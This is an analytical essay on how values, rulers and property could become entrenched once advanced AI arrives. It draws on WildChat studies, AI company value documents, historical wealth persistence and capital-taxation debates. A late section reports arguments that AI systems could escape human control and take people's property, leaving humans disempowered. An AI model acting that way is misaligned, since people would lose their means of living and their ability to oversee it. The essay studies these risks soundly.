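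The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread across it. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5-turbo.

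They also looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend would suggest the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates. When they followed the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

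Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The concepts people mention also don't necessarily reveal the values they hold. If every user asks about the same election, for example, the variety of concepts falls even if the users disagree about who should win. To find out whether the models changed anyone's values, researchers would have to randomly vary the answers people get from the models. Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

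Personalised chatbots might change what becomes entrenched. Qiu and colleagues argue that they would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Velmark might then keep its full variety of opinions for centuries while hardly any Velmarkers changed their minds.

### Company documents that set a model's values

AI companies already try to design the preferences of their systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It lists several Claude models among its contributors, so earlier systems have had some part in shaping the values of later ones.

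Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, as it appeared online in late November 2026, is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and plays a crucial role in training. It is therefore good evidence of the values the company intends. But Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so an assessor also has to observe what the model does.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, leaves open whether outsiders who review Claude's constitution will have any real authority to change it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make amendment difficult, because the document is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. That seems right while nobody knows how well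 the text works, but each company can still amend its own document, so neither document is formally entrenched against the company that wrote it.

Anthropic tells Claude to refuse any request to help someone concentrate power illegitimately, including requests from Anthropic itself. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI said that humanity should control how AI is used, and promised not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI could break that promise just by changing its policy, whereas Anthropic would have to train a model that no longer refused, which would take longer and involve more people who might object. Anthropic could still do so, because a model's refusal doesn't prevent its developer from building a replacement.

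It could also use a different model from the start. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised ones "don't fully fit" it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, objects that the rule against helping to concentrate power therefore doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. Anthropic's wording doesn't establish this, since a model could depart from the constitution in other ways and still keep this rule. Still, the objection concerns the most important gap, because somebody seizing power would most need an army's AI systems.

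### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Different starting values would matter less if people who thought for long enough ended up agreeing. Finnveden and colleagues say in *AGI and Lock-in* that most humans might eventually reach fairly similar ideas about what is good, and that institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it leads might all come to behave in much the same way.

They mention two reasons why this could happen. One is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which careful thinkers might discover from any starting point. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a large enough universe, many distant beings may reason as you do, so your decision to help promote their values is evidence that they will help promote yours. Everyone who accepted this argument might then act on a similar compromise, even though their values differed.

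If reflection does lead to agreement, the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* that many different sets of values could be kept stable would hold only for institutions that refuse to investigate some philosophical questions. For Velmark's distant future, whether the winners let people keep arguing would then matter much more than whether they supported national unity or religious revival. Which side won could still make a great difference to everyone who lived there in the meantime.

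One reason for doubt, according to MacAskill, is that even people who never fix a particular belief might reach different conclusions because they began with different beliefs or made different early choices about how to alter themselves. Nobody has observed a society that reflected freely for thousands of years, so there is little direct evidence either way.

Agreement alone wouldn't settle whether values are entrenched, since the simulated people in Qiu and colleagues' study came to agree by hearing their own opinions repeated. Agreement would be much better evidence if several groups with different values had reflected separately and reached the same conclusion. Groups that had all taken advice from the same AI system wouldn't count as separate.

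## Judging whether the distribution of property is entrenched

People who say that wealth in a country never changes hands may mean that the same families keep their property, that the gap between rich and poor stays just as wide, or that the laws on owning, selling and inheriting property stay in force. Any of these can last without the others. If sixty new families bought all of Velmark's coffee land, the owners would change, but the land would be as unequally divided as before.

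To find out whether families keep their holdings, an assessor has to follow particular people and their descendants. The assessor needs only the share owned by the richest tenth to measure inequality, or the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Neither figure identifies the owners. If Velmark redistributed its estates by lottery every ten years, its Gini coefficient for land would stay the same, but few families would keep their land for long. Evidence about the property rules comes from statutes and court decisions and, as with a constitution, from whether officials follow them.

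### Families in Florence and China

In 1427, the Republic of Florence carried out a tax survey that recorded the surnames, occupations and assets of about 10,000 households. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used these records to estimate how wealthy the people with each surname were. They then found about 800 of the same surnames in the city's tax records for 2011, belonging to 52,000 taxpayers.

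In Florence, taxpayers whose likely ancestors were at the 90th percentile for wealth in 1427 had about 12% more wealth in 2011 than those whose likely ancestors were at the 10th. The same comparison for earnings showed a 5% difference. Between those years, Florence had been a duchy, part of Napoleon's empire and part of the Kingdom of Italy. It is surprising that any measurable difference remained, because if each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, twenty generations would reduce it to about a millionth.

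Still, on these estimates, a surname ten times as wealthy as another in 1427 would be only 5–7% wealthier today. This is good evidence that an advantage can outlast many governments, but it also suggests that most families' fortunes came much closer together.

A shared surname doesn't prove descent, since someone called Bardi may have moved to Florence in 1900. Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare and typically Florentine surnames, and the estimates stayed the same or rose slightly. They also reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the trials produced a link as strong as the real one. Their use of surname averages is a more serious limit, because surnames accounted for only about 17% of the variation in wealth in 1427. A few families may therefore have kept far more than the averages suggest.

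China's Communist government tried to remove such advantages within a few years. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) follows three generations of rural families. Before the revolution, landlords and rich peasants, roughly the top tenth, owned six times as much land per household as everyone else. The government confiscated their land and gave it to the poor. The Gini coefficient for land within a county fell from 0.5 to below 0.1, and the old elite no longer owned more than poor peasants. During the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), the authorities also closed schools and universities for long periods and discriminated against the elite's children.

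By 2010, the grandchildren of the old elite nevertheless earned 16% more than other people their age and had over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues estimate that they had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth for income, compared with 10% if their grandparents' position had made no difference. The comparable figure for the United States is 14.1%.

Hidden property probably doesn't explain the recovery, because collectivisation from 1954 stopped families from building up land again, and the old elite went hungry more often than others in the famine of 1959–61. Alesina and colleagues found that the old elite's grandchildren worked longer hours, were more likely to think effort matters and did better on reading tests than other people with the same schooling. These differences were much larger among people who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents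 had died early. The recovery was also greater in counties with strong clans.

The families' holdings were therefore not entrenched, and neither were the property rules or the degree of inequality in land. But the families kept an ability to earn more than other people once the government allowed private business again. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller 2025) reports something similar after the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century, when families that had suffered more destruction put more effort into preparing their sons for the civil service examinations. The fact that a family is still rich is thus weak evidence that it has kept its property. If machines come to do all the work, an inherited talent for earning wages may be worth much less.

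### South Africa after apartheid

South Africa had abolished its racially discriminatory laws by 1991 and adopted a new constitution in 1994, and its governments since then have made reducing inequality a central aim. *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993-2017* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2021) found no sign that wealth became more equal. The richest tenth owned between 80% and 90% of all household wealth throughout the period, and the share of the richest thousandth rose from 22% to 31%. In 2017, the richest 3,500 adults owned about 15% of the country's wealth, slightly more than the poorest 32 million. The poorest half had more debts than assets.

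There are no complete records of who owns what in South Africa, so Chatterjee and colleagues estimated wealth partly from the income it produces. If a group receives 10% of all dividends, for example, they assume that it owns 10% of shares. Detailed tax records start only in 2010, so for earlier years they adjusted household surveys to allow for what surveys miss among the richest. The long-run trend is therefore less certain than the level in 2017, although every method they tried put the richest tenth's share of wealth above 80%.

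Chatterjee and colleagues found almost the same concentration of wealth among people in their twenties and thirties as among people over 60. If differences in wealth came mainly from saving over a lifetime, wealth should be more equal among the young. They therefore suggest that inheritance could play a central part in wealth inequality, and that the way assets were divided before 1993 may still be shaping how they are divided today.

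This is strong evidence that the degree of inequality can survive the end of both a government and some of its most important laws. It is much weaker evidence about particular families, because Chatterjee and colleagues did not follow them over time and had no tax data by race. The top tenth in 2017 could include many people whose parents owned nothing in 1993.

### Titles that outlast a government

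Sometimes a new government deliberately lets existing owners keep their property. In December 1815, the Spanish governor of East Florida granted 2,000 acres to Juan Percheman, an officer who had helped defend the province. Spain ceded Florida to the United States in an 1819 treaty. American land officials rejected Percheman's claim, and he went to court. The government's lawyers argued, among other things, that the Spanish governor had no power to make the grant.

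In *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the Supreme Court ruled for Percheman and gave a classic statement of the doctrine that private property survives a change of sovereign. When a country changes hands, the people owe allegiance to a new ruler, but "their relations to each other, and their rights of property remain undisturbed". The Court thought this would have been true even if the treaty ceding Florida hadn't mentioned property, and that even conquerors very rarely do more than replace the sovereign.

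An assessor who finds this doctrine in force has a reason to expect property to outlast the rulers, but not to expect any particular family to keep it, because the doctrine protects a buyer's title as much as the original owner's. According to the government, Percheman had already sold the land to Francis Sanchez in 1823, though Percheman said the sale was conditional. The doctrine doesn't protect people whose claims the old sovereign never recognised. A new government can also change the property law later, or decline to follow the doctrine at all, as the new rulers did in China.

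### When shares of wealth would stay fixed

In a simple model, holdings can last even without such a doctrine. Suppose that this year's resources produce all of next year's, and that whoever controls a resource also controls what it produces. If everyone reinvests everything at the same rate of return, the world gets richer but nobody's share changes. Someone with 1% of the world's resources today would still have 1% in a thousand years.

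If some owners spend part of their returns, their shares gradually shrink. Eventually the most patient owners hold almost everything, and shares become stable again. These owners may be people who care a great deal about their descendants, or organisations with a distant goal. In this model, a small gain today matters mainly because it lasts.

The model has described history poorly because people have been the most important productive resource. Except under slavery, someone who owns a factory doesn't own its workers, let alone the workers of the next century. Children from poor families can earn wages, save and start companies, while heirs to fortunes can spend them on things their parents didn't value. As long as production depends mainly on people whom nobody owns, neither the distribution of wealth nor the purposes it serves will automatically persist.

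AI might make the model much more accurate. The owner of a robot factory also owns the robots it makes, and if those robots can build and run another factory, he doesn't need anyone else's labour. He may also be able to choose the machines' goals, which he can't do with his grandchildren. If machines became cheap enough, wages might no longer cover food and housing, and people without property would have nothing to save. Theft, taxes and bad luck could still redistribute wealth, but saving from wages, one of the main forces that has done so, would be gone.

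### Why inequality might keep growing

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the wealth gap between the rich and everyone else tends to grow over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI and robots.

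They think he was wrong about the past because capital (everything productive apart from labour) has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulated more machines, each extra machine earned less and each hour of work became more valuable. Wages therefore rose, which partly offset the inequality caused by the rich saving more. In rich countries, the share of income that goes to owners of capital has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

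Robots that can operate other robots would remove this correction. Extra machines would stay useful no matter how few people there were to run them, and in Trammell and Patel's account capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers much more productive. That advantage would disappear, so they would stop catching up with rich countries, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

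In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and automation wouldn't make a cheap house much more productive. It would make company shares more productive, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock, while the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for stock ownership above 0.9.

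They suggest that income inequality might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest income inequality on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 is an illustration, not a forecast. Their figure for stocks is approximate because they calculated it from the holdings of four broad groups.

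Inequality would keep growing if people continued to save at different rates. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the return and the other 60%, so their fortunes grow at 9% and 6%. With continuous compounding, the thriftier owner has e^((0.09 − 0.06) × 100), or about 20 times as much as the other after a century, which is 95% of their combined wealth. (With annual compounding, the figures are 16 times and 94%.) The distribution changes in this example without any theft or change in the property rules.

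A difference in returns has the same effect. If both reinvest everything but one earns 11% and the other 10%, the first has 2.7 times as much after a century and 20 times as much after three. Large investors tend to earn more. Trammell and Patel mention that between 1980 and 2010 the biggest American university endowments got the highest returns, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

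Attitudes to risk also affect who holds wealth in the long run. An owner who stakes everything on one venture after another will eventually lose it all, and one who avoids all risk will fall behind. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

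In the past, heirs have often interrupted this process. If the thriftier owner's daughter spent 95% of her inheritance, the two families would be equally wealthy again. Trammell and Patel expect such shocks to become rarer, because AI may make the world more stable, and owners may find better ways to constrain their heirs or may not die at all. An heir who squandered a fortune could probably never recover it, because no wage would be high enough to rebuild it.

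If the argument is right, the property rules would stay in place, but inequality would rise towards an extreme and then stay there. Most of today's owners would lose nearly all their share to a few who started rich and saved the most, and only those few would have entrenched holdings. Even they might lose them. A commenter on the essay thinks AI systems are more likely than the heirs of today's rich to end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems will understand better than people do.

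### Albrecht's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way, but not that it will therefore reach 100%. Labour's share reaches zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital accumulates without limit. For capital to keep accumulating, the return on the next machine must stay high enough that people save instead of spending, however many machines already exist. If land, energy or another input becomes scarce, the return may fall too low, and capital's share could stop at 70% or 80%.

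Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht notes that the progress that makes AI a better substitute for workers also makes last year's AI less valuable. If savers want 3% a year for waiting and equipment loses 30% of its value each year, a machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. Cheaper robots would partly offset this because they would cost less to replace.

These are good reasons to doubt that wages will disappear. They matter for entrenchment because a society that still paid a quarter of its income in wages would keep producing new savers, some of whom would become rich. But Albrecht mostly treats savers as alike, while the inequality in the example of the two owners comes from a difference between them. If returns fell to 3%, people who wanted 4% would stop saving, while those content with 2% would continue. Total capital might then stop growing and still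 become more concentrated.

His other main objection is to taxing capital, which Trammell and Patel think would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they will respond to a tax by saving less until pre-tax returns have risen enough to compensate them. Firms then have fewer machines per worker, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it on consumption.

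That is a serious drawback while most people live on wages. It is a weaker objection if the aim is only to stop the gap between a few owners and everyone else from widening, because an owner who spends his fortune in response to the tax has stopped accumulating it. The choice is then partly between higher wages and less concentrated ownership, and it would get easier as wages became less important.

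### What Anthropic's public offering changes

Trammell and Patel expect the returns from AI to go increasingly to private investors. They point out that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI but an ordinary retirement account could not. The xAI example is already out of date, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic did the same on 19 November.

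*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion at $83 a share and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) describes the sale as bringing frontier AI to individual investors for the first time. The sale is clear evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that leading AI companies will stay private indefinitely.

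The sale did much less to spread ownership. At the offer price the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the new shareholders bought only about 5% of it. In October the company was considering reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individuals (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*), but even that would have been about 1% of Anthropic. Now that the shares trade publicly, individuals can buy more at the market price, but the half of households that together own 1% of American stocks can't afford many.

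Much of the gain also came before the public could buy shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, as well as over 1.1 billion other shares and awards. An option at that price let its holder pay $2.91 for a share that sold for $83. Fortune reported that the investment firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion.

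Investors who got shares at the offer price did well too. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, cites IPO expert Jay Ritter's estimate that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion by setting the price so low. But the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so someone who bought at the open had lost 13% by the close.

For now, AI is also creating new owners. Cameron cites estimates suggesting that nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper and that about 600 early ones have over $100 million. Most of them presumably weren't among the world's largest investors ten years ago, so their wealth is evidence against entrenchment. Trammell and Patel recognise that founders and early employees keep changing who holds wealth in this way, but argue that this will end when AI systems do their jobs, because the systems' owners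 will then get the founders' share as well.

They also argue that companies go public to reach a larger pool of money, and that few would bother if a handful of people owned almost all wealth. One company raised $81 billion from the public in 2026, but this doesn't test the claim, because the public still had that much to invest. A better test would be whether the next generation of AI companies goes public earlier or later in its growth, and what share of the gains is left for those who buy then.

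### The first owners of star systems

Unlike robots, stars can't be made in greater numbers. Under defence-dominance, the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely, so the first allocation would matter a great deal. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers several ways of making it. If whoever arrives first becomes the owner, the groups with the most power when settlement begins will get almost everything. If there is an auction, the richest will. A group with a brief lead from AI, which it might have lost within fifty years on Earth, could then turn that lead into a permanent share of the galaxy. Someone might instead design a fair procedure, but a mistake in it could also be permanent.

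The allocation may also come sooner than people expect. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. They could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. If AGI speeds up research as much as he expects, people might have to decide the allocation while the distribution of wealth on Earth is still changing quickly.

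The argument's weakest assumption is that defence will stay easier than attack. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented better ways to attack. He thinks the advantage could become permanent once nothing important is left to invent. Until then, an assessor should assign some probability, each century, to the invention of a weapon that makes star systems easy to take. Ownership of a star system, like any other ownership, also lasts only while someone enforces it.

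Defence-dominance doesn't prevent trade either. The thriftier of the two owners could buy the other's stars one by one, so holdings might become more concentrated without any fighting. MacAskill still expects the final distribution to depend very heavily on the first one, because people can trade only what they have. If Velmark receives 10 of the first 1,000 star systems and another country receives 400, Velmark may eventually have 5 or 20, but the two countries are unlikely to change places.

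Whoever makes the allocation could keep it open to change by granting leases of, say, a thousand years instead of permanent titles. But when a lease ended, somebody would have to be able to take the star system back from an occupant who refused to leave, which defence-dominance makes difficult. The leases would work better if the machines that run each settlement were built from the start to hand it over when the lease ends.

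### Taxes on capital and limits on inheritance

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. The example of the two owners shows why the rates need to rise with wealth, assuming that the thriftier owner still reinvests 90% of what is left after tax and the other 60%, and that the government spends the revenue on something else.

| Tax on returns | Growth of the two fortunes | Thriftier owner's share after 100 years |
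|---|---|---|
| None | 9% and 6% | 95% |
| A third of both owners' returns | 6% and 4% | 88% |
| A third of the thriftier owner's returns only | 6% and 6% | 50% |

A flat tax slows the divergence without stopping it. The tax in the last row stops it, provided the government raises the rate for whichever owner starts to pull ahead. The government would have to keep doing this for as long as it wanted the two owners to stay level, so the outcome depends on the stability of the government and its tax law.

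Owners can also move their capital. Trammell and Patel calculate that if owners earn 5% a year and invest all their earnings in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If they earn 100%, it takes a year. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and some could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's territory. Today, large countries can pressure a tax haven with little harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to pressure it.

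Land can't move, so a tax on natural resources avoids this problem, but it can't collect more than the income from those resources, which is currently only about 5% of the world's total. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise towards 100% if industry eventually fills all the available space. In a settled galaxy, a tax on star systems might therefore be far more useful than a land tax is now, but it would be hard to collect from owners whom nobody could attack.

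People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending. According to research that Trammell and Patel cite, around half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Taxing inheritances therefore discourages saving less than an equal tax on the living would. They suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. But if the richest people stop ageing, they may never leave an inheritance to tax.

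Another option is to require owners to spend. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which limits their growth when they earn 6% but barely slows it when they earn 50%. Trammell and Patel mention that governments could impose a minimum on individuals too. This minimum would have to rise along with returns to hold down the largest fortunes.

The law has also limited how far owners can control their property after death. Under a fee tail, land passed down the family line and no single heir could sell it outright. Most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. Today, a rich person can put money into a trust, whose managers pay his descendants an income without letting them spend the capital. Trammell and Patel expect more people to do this if extravagant heirs become the main threat to family fortunes.

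English and American law traditionally limits such trusts through the rule against perpetuities. The rule invalidates a future interest in property unless it is certain from the start that, within 21 years of the death of someone then alive, the interest will either definitely belong to someone or fail. If Velmark had this rule, a coffee planter could tie up his estate for his living grandchildren and roughly a generation after them, but not for descendants born five centuries later. In practice, the limit is usually around a hundred years.

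Many American states have weakened or abolished this rule for trusts. South Dakota did so in 1983, and Florida now allows trusts to last a thousand years. States have a reason to compete for trusts, which bring business to local banks and lawyers. One state's strict rule does little if a rich family can set up its trust in another. A permanent trust can still fail to keep a family rich. Its managers may invest badly, and if the number of descendants doubles every generation, each one's share of the income halves unless the fund grows to match.

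AI could remove some of these weaknesses, since a system built to follow the founder's instructions might manage the fund for centuries without neglecting it or stealing from it. Ending ageing would also undermine the rule where it still applies, because its 21 years begin with a death. A founder who named an ageless person in the trust might postpone the limit indefinitely. To keep the limit effective, a legislature would have to set a fixed number of years.

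## Checking whether one kind of entrenchment produces the others

A legislature can limit trusts or tax capital only if the owners of capital don't control the legislature. If Velmark's sixty coffee families decide who sits in parliament, their land gives them control of the government, and they can use the government to protect their land. If instead the generals can take the land whenever they like, the families own it only because the generals let them. In both cases, an observer would see the same families holding the same land under the same government. The difference would appear only in a serious dispute between the families and the generals.

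The earlier test measures how far one feature depends on another by comparing a creed's chances with and without the ruling party. To predict what will happen, we also need to know which feature sustains the other, since either can, and what would break the link.

| Pair | How the first can fix the second | How the second can fix the first | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers and rules | Rulers rewrite laws and choose judges | Succession or election laws keep one group in office | Soldiers or machines that obey the law over the ruler |
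| Rulers and values | Rulers control schools or the design of AI systems | People accept only rulers who share their creed | Sources of information outside the state |
| Rulers and ownership | Rulers seize property or give it to allies | Owners finance parties or private armies | Independent courts and limits on political spending |
| Rules and values | Laws require or forbid certain teaching | Judges and voters read the law in line with their beliefs | Private schools and open debate |
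| Rules and ownership | Property law protects existing holdings | Owners pay for laws that suit them | Political and economic reform at the same time |
| Values and ownership | Respect for property deters redistribution | Owners control newspapers or the AI that people consult | Many independent owners of media and AI |

### How an elite can offset lost votes

Giving people the vote may not raise their wages. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model has a small elite of producers and a much larger number of citizens, who own only their labour. Under one set of economic institutions, employers compete for workers and pay them the full value of what they produce. Under the other, the elite holds wages down, which reduces output but makes the elite richer.

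The two groups compete for power in every period. Democracy gives citizens more formal power. Either group can also buy actual power, for example by bribing officials, capturing political parties or paying paramilitaries. Citizens sometimes gain actual power by organising, with unpredictable success. The group with more power in total chooses the economic institutions for that period and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

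Suppose Velmark has 600,000 workers who each produce 100 crowns a year, and that holding wages down destroys a tenth of this output and leaves the workers half of the rest. Each worker loses 55 crowns a year, and each of the sixty families gains 450,000. The workers lose more in total than the families gain. But if a crown buys the same influence whoever spends it, spending one is worth about 8,000 times as much to a family as to a worker, so in the model only the families spend money on politics.

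Now suppose Velmark becomes a democracy, and it would take 120,000 crowns a year to cancel the advantage this gives the workers. Each family spends 2,000 crowns more, and low wages are exactly as likely as under the dictatorship. This happens because each family keeps spending until one more crown would bring it only one crown of expected benefit. The vote makes power harder to win, but it doesn't change what power is worth or how much influence another crown buys, so the families stop spending at the same chance of winning as before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

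The offset is complete only under particular assumptions. It is incomplete if money buys less influence in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because the elite then wins less often once people can vote. It is also incomplete if each extra bit of influence costs more than the last.

In a second version of the model, abolishing democracy takes more power than controlling economic policy. Democracy can then last a long time while the elite usually gets the economic institutions it wants, a pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. The elite can even get its way on wages more often than under a dictatorship, because it spends so heavily in the hope of ending democracy. This result depends on assumptions about how chance affects citizens' ability to organise. Citizens still prefer democracy if it gives them public services they value.

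### When political reform changes the economy

In the model, democracy can last if it gives citizens such a large advantage that an elite that spent nothing would have no chance of winning. The elite may then give up. But its members may keep spending if they expect one another to do so, so the same constitution could lead to either result.

Reform that extends the vote is also more likely to work if it reduces what money can buy or what the elite would gain by winning. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the American South with England. After the Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but the landowners kept their plantations. Once Northern troops had left, the landowners used intimidation and violence to stop black workers from voting, restricted their movement and kept their wages low. More effective reforms took almost another hundred years. In England, the revolution of 1688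 removed the Stuart king and strengthened Parliament. It also led to the end of established privileges and trading monopolies, which reduced the actual power of those who had benefited from them.

England and the South can illustrate the argument but can't test it, because they are only two cases and differed in many other ways. Studies comparing many countries have produced conflicting results on whether democracies have different economic policies from dictatorships. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the same people always make up the elite. Yet they point out that in parts of Africa after independence, and in Bolivia and Mexico, new elites replaced the old ones and adopted some of their worst practices. Their model can't explain why those practices lasted when the rulers changed.

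If advanced AI let machines do all the work, owners would gain nothing by holding down wages, but they could still gain a great deal by avoiding taxes on their machines. Citizens could no longer strike, which is one of the main ways they have gained actual power by organising. The model is therefore still a reason to worry about owners capturing a democracy, although they would no longer share the landowners' motive of keeping wages low.

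### Whether ownership can outlast labour and force

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing after full automation, but they assume that somebody will still enforce property rights. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks this is unlikely. He endorses an argument by the researcher Jan Kulveit that people's share of capital would fall towards zero, along with their share of useful military force and their ability to make threats. They would then lose control of the state, which enforces their property rights.

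thezvi quotes others who share this doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still obeying people and the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If they didn't, he would expect abundance to change how everyone understood property.

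AI systems might take property from people, or the few people who controlled the AI might stop supporting everyone else. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) addresses the first danger. It argues that in a competitive AI economy, people would not stay in charge by default even if they owned all the capital at the start. The economist Carvalho addresses the second in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that throughout history, the owners of capital have needed other people's labour and skill, and armies have needed people to fight. If AI ended this dependence, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo public education. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

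*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, however, points out that even if labour became worthless, some people would by default still own capital, which would bring in a large income. This is a good answer to the claim that losing wages automatically means losing property, but it doesn't address what happens if whoever commands the police stops enforcing the owners' claims.

The sceptics have some historical support. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* says that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent, and mentions the European aristocracy. Carvalho recalls the samurai, who lost their position in Japanese society once conscripts with modern rifles could defeat them. But the samurai's power rested on a skill, so their case is better evidence about people who live by their work than about people who own land or shares.

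### Two reasons the payments might continue

Trammell returned to this question in June 2026 with a colleague at Epoch AI. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) note that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. In principle, such transfers could continue indefinitely.

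Support for the elderly is the weakest part of this evidence, because they vote, many have children who work, and most workers expect to be old one day. The disabled and the destitute are a better comparison, because many taxpayers don't expect to join them. But all these groups live in countries where most adults work and the government depends on those workers. Their pensions and benefits show that a working majority will support a minority, but are much weaker evidence about whether a few owners would support almost everyone.

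The payments would at least be cheap. If output grew a hundredfold while the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output. thezvi agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, provided somebody could still enforce it. He calls such support charity once its recipients have no leverage.

Trammell and Ho also suggest that owners could enforce the arrangement on one another. When a rich citizen cheats on his taxes today, other rich citizens' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. They support that system partly because it would punish them too if they cheated.

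Ten owners might each pay 10 million crowns a year towards everyone else's income and refuse to trade with any owner who stops. If losing that trade would cost an owner 50 million, each will pay. But if all ten agree to stop, each saves 10 million and nobody punishes anyone. The threat of punishment can therefore keep established payments going, but it could just as well support an agreement to pay nothing. Ten owners could also reach such an agreement more easily than ten million could, so the threat would protect the payments less as ownership became more concentrated.

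Trammell and Ho raise a similar doubt about relying on philanthropy in which owners make annual gifts as a condition of cooperating with one another. A shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

### Giving AI systems property

A third reply is to let AI systems own things. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems with wages and savings would have something to lose if property law collapsed. He means future systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

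Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. In his view, the main reason they don't is that everybody else would then fear being next, and would work and invest less. AI systems might leave human property alone for the same reason, even if people did no work and lived off what they owned. The proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) instead relies, as Assadi describes it, on AI systems wanting to buy human labour.

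Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Expropriation did not cause all of this, since there was also a civil war. China's land reform also fits his argument. The poor peasants who received the landlords' fields had reason to fear that they would be expropriated next, because they began to lose the fields to collectivisation in 1954.

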